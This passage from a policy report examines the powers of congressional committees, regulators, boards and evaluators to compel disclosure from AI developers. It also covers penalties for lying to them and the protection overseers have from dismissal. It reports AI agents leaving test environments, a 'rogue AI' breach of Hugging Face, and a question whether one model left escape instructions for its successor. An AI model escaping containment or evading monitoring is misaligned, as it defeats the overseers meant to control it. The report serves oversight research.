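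The Senate's enforcement statute also works well against private parties. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, about how it screened ads for sex trafficking. Its chief executive refused to comply, so the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him. A judge ordered him to produce the documents about ten months after the subpoena. Ten months is a long time in AI development, but the dispute over Miers took much longer.

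Congress may find it harder to get information from a company that does secret work for the government. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, and an appeals court pushed Congress and the executive branch to negotiate. An administration could also sue to keep an AI developer from handing over records of classified projects.

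**Regulators and attorneys general.** In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which cites Axios. It also plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

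The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so it might not be interested in a dangerous internal project that has affected no customer. Its chairman also belongs to the White House's AI task force, and the president opposes slowing AI development. The commission could narrow or end the inquiry, although the politics do not show that it is weak.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models, including the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued the company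 within two months. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of his case came from the subpoena, because OpenAI had also published its own findings.

By the autumn, members of Congress had mostly sent letters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats asked OpenAI, among other things, whether one model had left instructions to help the next escape its constraints. As the minority party, they could not compel an answer.

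Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, was better placed. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that on September 9 he sent OpenAI 16 questions and a demand for records about its handling of rogue AI activity, with a deadline of October 1. He complained that the company had redacted important details from what it published. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that he found the outside evaluators' access too limited because they could not query the main model involved.

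OpenAI publicly replied by pointing to its own investigation and report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, where the president of the evaluation group METR called for more public disclosure. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley's letter was a request, and his party loses control of the Senate's committees in January.

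Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Congress will issue a large number of subpoenas. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats' oversight agenda is set to include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A select committee on AI is also possible, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

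Much of lawmakers' immediate attention is on the chipmaker Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have promised to investigate, and the statements it includes from November 22 and 23 concern Nvidia, its exports to China and the president's part in restoring its chief executive. Three House committees, including the intelligence committee, had arranged to interview the chief executive at the start of December. The same committees could question the head of an AI developer, but so far the incoming majority has promised subpoenas more often than it has said which AI records it wants.

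**Private lawsuits.** An opponent in a lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information. In discovery, the stage before a civil trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit structure.

Discovery in that case brought out evidence about OpenAI's leadership that the company had not published. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that before the independent directors dismissed Altman, he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Both had left OpenAI by the time he testified, so a director could not have used section 220(d) to question either one. Musk's lawyers also obtained private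 notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk.

Musk lost anyway, because an advisory jury found on May 18, 2026, that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the deadlines were two or three years, depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that Musk had been so close to its early workings that he should have known sooner. Overseers who spend years asking for records before suing could also miss the deadline.

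### Looking for a log that nobody has mentioned

The table compares what different overseers can demand.

| Overseer | Records | Testimony | Former staff and suppliers | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Yes, subject to privilege | Yes | Yes | Contempt vote or civil suit |
| Inspector general | Yes, unless the agency's head halts the inquiry | Current employees must usually cooperate | Usually documents only | Report to Congress; court order for outsiders |
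| Company director | Yes | No | No | Suit in the Court of Chancery |
| Trustee with shares | Mostly formal records | No | No | Suit, after showing a proper purpose |
| Safety staff | What their permissions allow | No | No | Complaint to managers or the board |
| Embedded evaluator | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | No, unless they agree | Contract remedies |
| FTC | Yes, within its legal remit | Yes | Yes | Federal court order |

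Suppose an overseer has seen five numbered reports of AI agents leaving their test environments, and one of them is number 31. Someone is probably keeping a log that nobody has mentioned.

In an intelligence agency, the inspector general can have staff search the program's files and interview the engineers without knowing what the log is called. If a contractor holds the log, the inspector general can subpoena it. The agency's head might halt the inquiry, but at the CIA, the intelligence committees would learn of this within days. They could then request every incident record, issue a subpoena, or withhold part of the program's money until the log arrived. If the president claimed privilege, withholding money would probably get the log sooner than going to court.

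At an AI company, a safety researcher who noticed the same gap would have to ask permission to see the project's files, and a manager could refuse. A director could demand all incident records since a certain date and sue if the company held them back. Suing would put the director in open conflict with management, and it might come too late to affect a model's release. If the engineer who kept the log had left the company, she could ignore the director's calls. If an outside monitoring service held the log, the director would have to go through the company to get it.

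The FTC could demand the log from the company, the engineer and the monitoring service, but its staff have never seen report number 31 and may not know to ask for the log. A broad demand can partly solve this problem. The commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, and a request like that would probably cover this kind of log even if nobody at the FTC knew it existed. The company would then have to hand it over, contest the demand, or conceal the log and risk penalties.

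## Penalties for lying to an overseer

Congressional committees and inspectors general can check only a small part of what they are told about secret programs, so they rely partly on witnesses' fear of being prosecuted for lying. An executive who lies to a company's board usually risks being fired or sued, but not imprisoned.

### What prosecutors must prove

The main federal offenses are false statements, perjury and obstruction. Each normally carries up to five years in prison.

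**False statements.** Section 1001 of the federal criminal code is the broadest because it doesn't require an oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury*, prosecutors must prove four things:

- The person made a false statement, used a false document, or concealed a fact through a trick or scheme.
- They acted knowingly and willfully, which means they knew that the statement was false and that making it was unlawful.
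- The falsehood was material. It must have been capable of influencing the body that received it, even if nobody believed it.
- The matter fell within the jurisdiction of one of the three branches of the federal government.

Correcting a lie later is not a defense, although a quick correction can make it harder to prove that the lie was material. Concealment is harder to prosecute than a false answer because prosecutors must show that the person had a specific legal duty to disclose. Federal employees' general ethical duty to report waste and fraud is not enough. An official is therefore much safer from prosecution when keeping quiet about a secret program than when lying about it.

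Section 1001 covers fewer false statements when they are made to Congress. After a 1995 Supreme Court decision, several courts held that the section protected only the executive branch. Congress extended it to all three branches in 1996. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* explains that in congressional matters the section applies only to administrative business, including documents that the law requires someone to submit, and to investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. Congress set these limits to protect ordinary people who write to their representatives, but they might also exclude a false reply to an individual member. No committee authorized the 23 questions that House Democrats sent OpenAI, so a false answer would probably not have been a crime under section 1001.

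**Perjury** requires an oath authorized by federal law and a material statement that the witness does not believe. Under the general perjury statute, prosecutors need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and corroborating evidence. The statement must also be literally false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a businessman was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the questioner should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

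Section 1505, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees* (2011), makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct an inquiry by a chamber or committee of Congress, or a pending proceeding before a federal agency. Acting corruptly means having an improper purpose, and it can include lying, withholding documents or destroying them. An engineer who deletes a log to keep it from a Senate committee could commit this crime without saying anything.

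### Officials who misled Congress

Prosecutors use section 1001 regularly. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court data, counted 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions under it in the first half of fiscal year 2026. But prosecutors have rarely prosecuted senior officials for misleading Congress about secret programs, and the best-known cases led to little punishment.

In 1973 Richard Helms, who had just left as CIA director, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agency had not passed money to opponents of Chile's president, Salvador Allende. It had spent millions of dollars on them. Time's *Helms Makes a Deal* recounts that his lawyer warned the government that a trial on serious charges would expose national secrets. The attorney general took the threat seriously, and after months of bargaining the Justice Department charged Helms with only two misdemeanor counts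 of failing to answer fully and accurately. He pleaded no contest in 1977. The judge told him he stood in disgrace, then fined him $2,000 and suspended a two-year sentence. Helms said he did not feel disgraced, and his lawyer said Helms would wear the conviction "like a badge of honor".

Former colleagues argued that Helms's real mistake was agreeing to discuss secret operations with a committee that did not oversee the CIA. Time reports that a retired agency lawyer said officers had always referred such questions to the oversight subcommittees. This is a poor excuse for lying, but it points to a limit on the penalty, which a witness can usually avoid by declining to answer. At a House hearing in 2006, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales repeatedly replied that the answers were classified and said "I don't know" at least 21 times, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science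 policy group. The committee's Republican chairman complained that he could not do his job, but Gonzales committed no crime by refusing.

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 in response to threats like the one Helms's lawyer made. The act lets judges review secret evidence before a trial and replace some of it with summaries. The executive can still refuse to release evidence needed for a fair trial, and the judge may then have to dismiss the case, as happened in the Iran–Contra prosecutions.

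A panel of judges had appointed Lawrence Walsh, the prosecutor in that affair, under a law then in force, so he did not answer to the Justice Department in the usual way. He charged 14 people and obtained 11 convictions, including guilty pleas. The table lists the outcomes for eight officials whose cases involved misleading Congress or other investigators.

| Official | Charge or conviction | What happened next |
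|---|---|---|
| Robert McFarlane, former national security adviser | Pleaded guilty to four misdemeanors of withholding information from Congress, 1988 | Pardon, 1992 |
| Oliver North, National Security Council | Jury convicted him of helping to obstruct Congress and of two other crimes, 1989 | Appeals court set the verdict aside, 1990; case ended, 1991 |
| Joseph Fernandez, CIA | Charged with lying to the CIA's inspector general and a presidential commission | Judge dismissed the case after the attorney general withheld classified evidence, 1989 |
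| John Poindexter, national security adviser | Jury convicted him of conspiracy, obstruction and lying to Congress, 1990 | Appeals court reversed, 1991 |
| Elliott Abrams, State Department | Pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors of withholding information from Congress, 1991 | Pardon, 1992 |
| Alan Fiers, CIA | Pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors of withholding information from Congress, 1991 | Pardon, 1992 |
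| Clair George, CIA | Jury convicted him of lying to Congress, 1992 | Pardon before sentencing, 1992 |
| Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary | Charged with lying to Congress and investigators, 1992 | Pardon before trial, 1992 |

None of the eight went to prison. Congress had given North and Poindexter immunity to make them testify at its hearings, which let it learn sooner what had happened. But both men won their appeals, mainly because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at their trials. The court in Poindexter's case also found the word "corruptly" too vague to cover lying to Congress, which is why Congress defined it in 1996. President George H. W. Bush, who issued the pardons, had been vice president during the affair.

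James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was never charged. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked him at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Clapper first called his reply the "least untruthful" one he could give in public, but later told the committee that it was "clearly erroneous" and that he had not been thinking of the phone records program. Wyden said his office had sent him the question a day before the hearing and asked for a correction afterwards. The five-year deadline for bringing charges passed in March 2018.

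Clapper would have been difficult to prosecute because, if a jury believed his second explanation, he had not lied knowingly. The case is more troubling for oversight because Wyden, who had read about the program as a member of the intelligence committee, already knew the answer was false. Secrecy rules kept him from saying so in public. The penalty for lying was supposed to protect the public record when overseers could not correct it themselves, and it failed.

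### The executive as prosecutor

A committee that thinks a witness lied depends on the Justice Department to bring charges, as it does for contempt of Congress. In 1999, Congress let the independent counsel law expire, under which Lawrence Walsh had been appointed to investigate the Iran-Contra affair. The attorney general can still appoint a special counsel from outside the department, but can also remove one for misconduct or other good cause.

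Control over prosecution can also produce charges that look political. In September 2025, the Justice Department charged James Comey, a former FBI director and critic of President Trump, with lying to a Senate committee in 2020 and obstructing its work. Trump had publicly called for action against him days earlier. A judge dismissed the case two months later because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Officials who see such a case may come to fear a future president more than the committee questioning them.

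An official who lies to an overseer can still be fired, and companies can impose that penalty too. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that Andrew McCabe, the FBI's former deputy director, had lacked candor with investigators, sometimes under oath. The attorney general fired him, and prosecutors later declined to charge him. McCabe denied misleading anyone on purpose, and a 2021 settlement restored his pension.

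The threat of prosecution probably makes officials choose their words carefully more than it makes them volunteer the truth. That is still useful, because an overseer can learn where to look from a refusal or a strangely narrow answer. Private executives may have more reason to fear prosecution than officials do, because officials belong to the same executive branch as the prosecutors.

### Why lying to a board is rarely a crime

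A company's board is not part of the government and cannot put an executive under oath, so neither section 1001 nor the perjury laws cover lies told to it. Lies between private parties are mostly not crimes unless someone loses money or property, so employers and civil courts deal with them.

Under Delaware law, officers owe the company a duty of loyalty, which includes being honest with directors about matters the board has to decide. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must also report serious problems they discover within their area of responsibility. A board can dismiss an executive who misleads it, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023. The company can also sue for damages, and shareholders can sometimes sue on its behalf. But damages depend on the company having suffered a loss, and it may not have suffered one if a model escaped without doing any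 harm.

Lying to the board can be a crime under fraud law. Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, means using electronic communications in a scheme to take money or property by deception. An executive who hid an AI model's escape to collect a safety bonus could be guilty of it, but one who hid the escape to keep a product launch on schedule probably would not be. The second executive would have deprived the board of information, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of information they need for an economic decision is not enough for wire fraud.

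Securities fraud applies when a lie affects people who buy or sell shares, even if the company is not listed on a stock exchange. In 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the unlisted blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, and she was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison. If an AI executive's false assurance to the board ends up in what the company tells investors, the executive could be charged with deceiving the investors, but not with deceiving the board.

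### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not listed. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company had ruled out a listing that year, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new target. OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors, so securities fraud law already covers what it tells them.

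A listing adds several rules against deception:

- **Auditors.** Rule 13b2-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits directors and officers from making materially false or misleading statements to the accountants who audit the company. Congress strengthened this protection in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The SEC can bring a civil case, and the Justice Department can prosecute willful violations, for which the maximum is 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.
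- **Signed reports.** The chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's annual and quarterly reports. They face up to 10 years for knowingly signing a false certification and up to 20 for doing so willfully. They also have to certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about major weaknesses in financial controls.
- **Public statements.** Shareholders who lose money because of a false statement can sue together. A company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

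The auditor rule comes closest of these to a penalty for lying to an internal overseer. But it covers only lies to accountants examining the company's finances, not lies to embedded evaluators or to the kind of internal audit team that Schuett proposes. Prosecutors also need strong evidence of intent. In 2010 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a software company's former finance chief, partly because the government had not proved that he knowingly misled the auditors.

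An accountant might still ask about escaped models, because a company may have to disclose likely lawsuits or set money aside for them. A false answer would matter if it could affect the accounts. But a company as large as Anthropic could argue that an escape with no victims was financially trivial, even though a safety overseer might consider it the most important event of the year.

### False statements in AI laws

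Newer legislation deals directly with lies about AI risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the most advanced models. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It will lapse on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed it.

| Law or bill | What it prohibits | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
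|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how it manages that risk; for large developers, also about compliance with their own safety framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Essentially the same statements, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's attorney general |
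| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request from the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, other cases | The same kind of information in reply to a national authority or an approved testing body | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher for large companies | National authorities |
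| FRONTIER Act bill, reports on new models | Knowingly inaccurate statements, or conveying a false impression | $1 million per violation, counted daily | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act bill, registration | False information in a developer's disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act bill, replies to an outside assessment | Material misrepresentations or omissions by the largest developers | $1 million per violation, counted daily | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

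None of these provisions makes lying punishable by prison. The criminal penalty in the FRONTIER Act bill, up to 10 years in prison, applies only to willfully breaking an emergency order to restrict a model. SB 53 and the bill's rule on model reports excuse statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but the European Commission can fine a provider that was merely negligent.

The American fines are small for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum rises with a company's revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone, which The Tech Portal puts at $33.24 billion, is about $1 billion. The bill's daily fines could also add up. A false report left uncorrected for 90 days might cost a developer $90 million if a court treated it as a continuing violation.

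SB 53 doesn't limit its ban to public statements or official filings, so it might cover a false assurance to an embedded evaluator. The ban would be harder to apply to an executive who lies to the company's own board, because the law governs statements by the developer, and here the developer is the one being deceived. The FRONTIER Act bill is narrower, covering only particular documents. It would also stop states from enforcing many of their own rules on disclosing AI risks. If courts read that restriction broadly, the bill could remove the only American rule that might punish a lie to an evaluator.

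The bill would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess developers. It forbids them from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in their reports. An organization that did so would lose its license, but the bill sets no fine.

Section 1001 could matter more than any of these provisions because it already covers companies' statements to federal agencies. Courts have convicted corporations under it, and a company can be liable for an employee who lies within the scope of the job and partly to benefit the company. The maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. When a law requires a developer to report incidents to a federal agency, lying in the report is a crime under Section 1001 even if the AI law provides only for civil fines. A false answer to the Federal Trade Commission's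 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic would carry the same risk.

### One false answer to six listeners

If an executive at a listed AI developer says that "no model has left its test environment", knowing that one has, the legal consequences depend almost entirely on whom the executive tells. In the table, the inspector general works at an agency that buys the company's models, and the evaluator's contract requires the company to give accurate information.

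| Listener | Rule broken | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Section 1001; perjury if under oath; obstruction | Five years in prison for each offense, and fines | Justice Department | A knowing, material lie in a committee inquiry; an oath for perjury; a corrupt purpose for obstruction |
| Inspector general | Section 1001 | Five years, and fines | Justice Department, usually after a referral | A knowing, material lie about a federal matter |
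| Company's board | Duty of loyalty | Dismissal and damages | The board, or shareholders suing for the company | A knowing lie about something important; a loss, for damages |
| Embedded evaluator | The contract; possibly SB 53 | Contract damages; possibly a $1 million fine on the company | The evaluator; California's attorney general | A breach of contract; a materially false statement about catastrophic risk |
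| Listed company's auditor | Rule 13b2-2 | 20 years and $5 million if willful | SEC; Justice Department for crimes | A material falsehood connected with the audit or an SEC filing; willfulness for a crime |
| Federal agency | Section 1001; obstruction if a proceeding is pending | Five years for each offense, and fines | Justice Department | A knowing, material lie about the agency's business; a corrupt purpose for obstruction |

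The board and the evaluator are the overseers closest to the models, but the penalties for lying to them are the weakest. Lying to an accountant who knows little about AI carries a stronger penalty than lying to a specialist who is checking whether the models are under control.

Requiring evaluators to report to a federal agency would give them some of the protection against being lied to that they now lack, without a new criminal offense. Federal law already lets prosecutors charge someone who willfully causes another person to commit a criminal act, even if that other person is innocent. An executive who deceived an evaluator, knowing that the evaluator had to report to the agency, could therefore be lying to the agency through the evaluator.

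If the FRONTIER Act became law, section 1001 might cover some lies told to licensed assessors. The Congressional Research Service notes that several courts have applied the section to lies told to state, local or private bodies about matters involving federal money or regulation. But one federal appeals court has refused to apply it to lies told to a private company about a federal contract. Congress could settle the question by stating in the law that section 1001 covers what developers tell assessors.

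The wording of the overseer's question also matters. An executive might claim that a model which sent messages to an outside server never "left" its environment, because its weights stayed where they were. After *Bronston*, a careful overseer would ask for every occasion since a certain date on which any model sent, received or changed data outside its assigned systems, and would ask who keeps the records. An executive who answered falsely would then find it much harder to blame a misunderstanding.

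## Protection from dismissal

An overseer who asks precise questions learns more but is more likely to annoy someone who can dismiss them. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump dismissed many federal overseers, and the Supreme Court greatly reduced Congress's power to protect them.

### Three kinds of job security in government

**Members of Congress** are the most secure, because the executive branch cannot dismiss them. Voters can replace them, and each chamber can expel a member by a two-thirds vote. The Constitution also protects what members say in their legislative work. In 1971, at a subcommittee hearing, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court later held that prosecutors could not question him or his aides about the hearing. Senator Wyden would probably have had similar protection if he had contradicted James Clapper at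 the 2013 hearing, although the Senate could have punished him for breaking its secrecy rules.

A member can still lose a place on an intelligence committee. In January 2025 House Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's Florida home. Johnson said the decision was the House's own.

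**Officials with for-cause protection** can lose their jobs only for reasons set out in a statute, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a disagreement over policy is not enough.

**Inspectors general** have weaker protection. The president may dismiss one for any reason but must give Congress a detailed written explanation 30 days beforehand. Congress can object during that time but cannot stop the dismissal.

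### The inspectors general

The notice rule had already proved weak in 2020, when Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Atkinson had alerted Congress to a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Trump gave Congress the required notice but put Atkinson on leave at once, so he could not work during his last month. In 2022 Congress restricted this use of leave and required more detailed reasons for removing an inspector general.

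On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense and State departments, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight of them sued, and in September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. To get their jobs back, they had to show "irreparable harm", and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she did not think losing 30 days of work met that standard. Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

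A president who ignores the notice rule therefore ends up in much the same position as one who follows it, although the inspector general loses a month that they might have used to finish a report or brief a committee. Senior senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin wrote to Trump asking for the reasons he had not given, but Congress did not make him reinstate anyone.

### The privacy board

Trump also dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. That left one member, too few for the board to act formally. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

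The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's statute gives members six-year terms but does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton overturned the firing of Democratic members, finding that the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body implied such a limit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Without it, he wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July an appeals court put his ruling on hold. According to Bloomberg Law, the court's view was that a statute has to restrict removal explicitly.

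The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and did not hear the board members' arguments until November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that their lawyer relied on two changes Congress had made to the board. Congress had moved it out of the Executive Office of the President, and in 2007 had deleted a clause in the original 2004 law under which members served at the president's pleasure. The appeals court had not ruled by mid-November, so the dismissals remained in effect.

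Because of the delay, Felten could not return to his seat even if he won now. According to Walton's 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he could serve until January 29, 2026, at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he has missed most of two years of it.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the FTC, whose members had for-cause protection. In March 2025 Trump dismissed her and the other Democratic commissioner, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim that either had neglected their duties or done anything wrong.

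On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to do so. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president.
2. Officials who use that power do so on the president's behalf and must answer to him.
3. They can answer to him only if he can dismiss them at will.
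4. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court, all of which are executive powers.
5. Congress therefore cannot restrict the president's reasons for dismissing its members.

The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also predicted "chaos" because the majority had left so much unsettled.

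Under the ruling, the president can now dismiss the FTC commissioners responsible for the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic for pursuing it or for failing to.

**The Federal Reserve.** On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, by five votes to four (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). The majority relied on the history of American central banking, which an overseer of intelligence agencies could not easily invoke. But the case shows how for-cause protection should work. Trump had accused Lisa Cook, a governor, of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The court found that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

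The court accepted that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power. It pointed to an earlier decision that treated investigating and reporting as helping Congress do its own work. The privacy board could use this argument, since it reviews programs and gives advice but does not regulate anyone. However, the court wrote that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president, and the board is part of the executive branch. Protection from dismissal would be easier to defend if Congress moved such a body into the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, is already in that branch, and the president cannot dismiss its head.

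**Inferior officers** work under an agency head or another senior officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had previously let Congress protect some of them from dismissal, but did not say in *Slaughter* whether Congress still can. The court also left unclear whether the president can directly dismiss someone whom an agency head appointed. A federal appeals court will soon have to consider similar questions. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) reports that all its judges, rather than the usual three, will hear a challenge to the dismissal of immigration judges, which the administration based on the president's constitutional powers.

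The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with other controls, such as requiring a minimum number of members before an agency may act. With a regulator, this might restrain a president, who could not use the agency's powers after dismissing too many members. With an oversight body, it would let a president stop the body's work by dismissing members. The privacy board already has such a rule, and Trump stopped its formal work by dismissing three members.

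### Procedures that an agency writes for itself

CIA officers have less job security than most federal employees because the agency's director has broad power to dismiss them. But when the government moved to dismiss intelligence officers because of their temporary work on diversity programs, some of them won a case in July 2026. According to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*, an appeals court agreed that they had no right to keep their jobs but held that the agencies had to follow their own regulation, which let officers seek another post or appeal. The government has asked the full court to review the decision.

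The case matters for companies because the employer itself had written the procedure at issue. The officers could not prevent their dismissal, but they could insist that the agency follow the steps it had promised.

Officials who handle secrets can also lose the ability to do their jobs without being dismissed. An agency can revoke an official's security clearance, and since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally declined to judge whether the agency had good grounds. An AI company can do much the same by cancelling an employee's access to a project.

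### Who can dismiss a company's overseers

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Illegal reasons include race, sex and some kinds of whistleblowing. Few employees have a contract that gives them more protection.

Directors are usually safer from management than employees are, because a chief executive cannot dismiss them. In a Delaware corporation, shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without cause, though a charter can change who holds that power. An embedded evaluator's post lasts only as long as the contract.

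| Overseer | Who can dismiss them | What the dismisser must show |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Their chamber, by a two-thirds vote | Nothing specified in the Constitution |
| Inspector general | The president | Written reasons, 30 days before |
| Privacy board member | The president, while the appeal continues | Nothing, though the case may change this |
| FTC commissioner | The president | Nothing, since *Slaughter* |
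| Federal Reserve governor | The president | Cause, after hearing the governor's side |
| Company director | Shareholders | Usually nothing |
| Safety employee | Managers | Usually nothing, but the reason must be legal |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Whatever the contract requires |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI confirmed on October 1, 2026, that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The article also reports an allegation that confidential material went to an outside safety organization.

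Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he said a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor the reasoning its AI agents produce as they work.

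Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three who were dismissed said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

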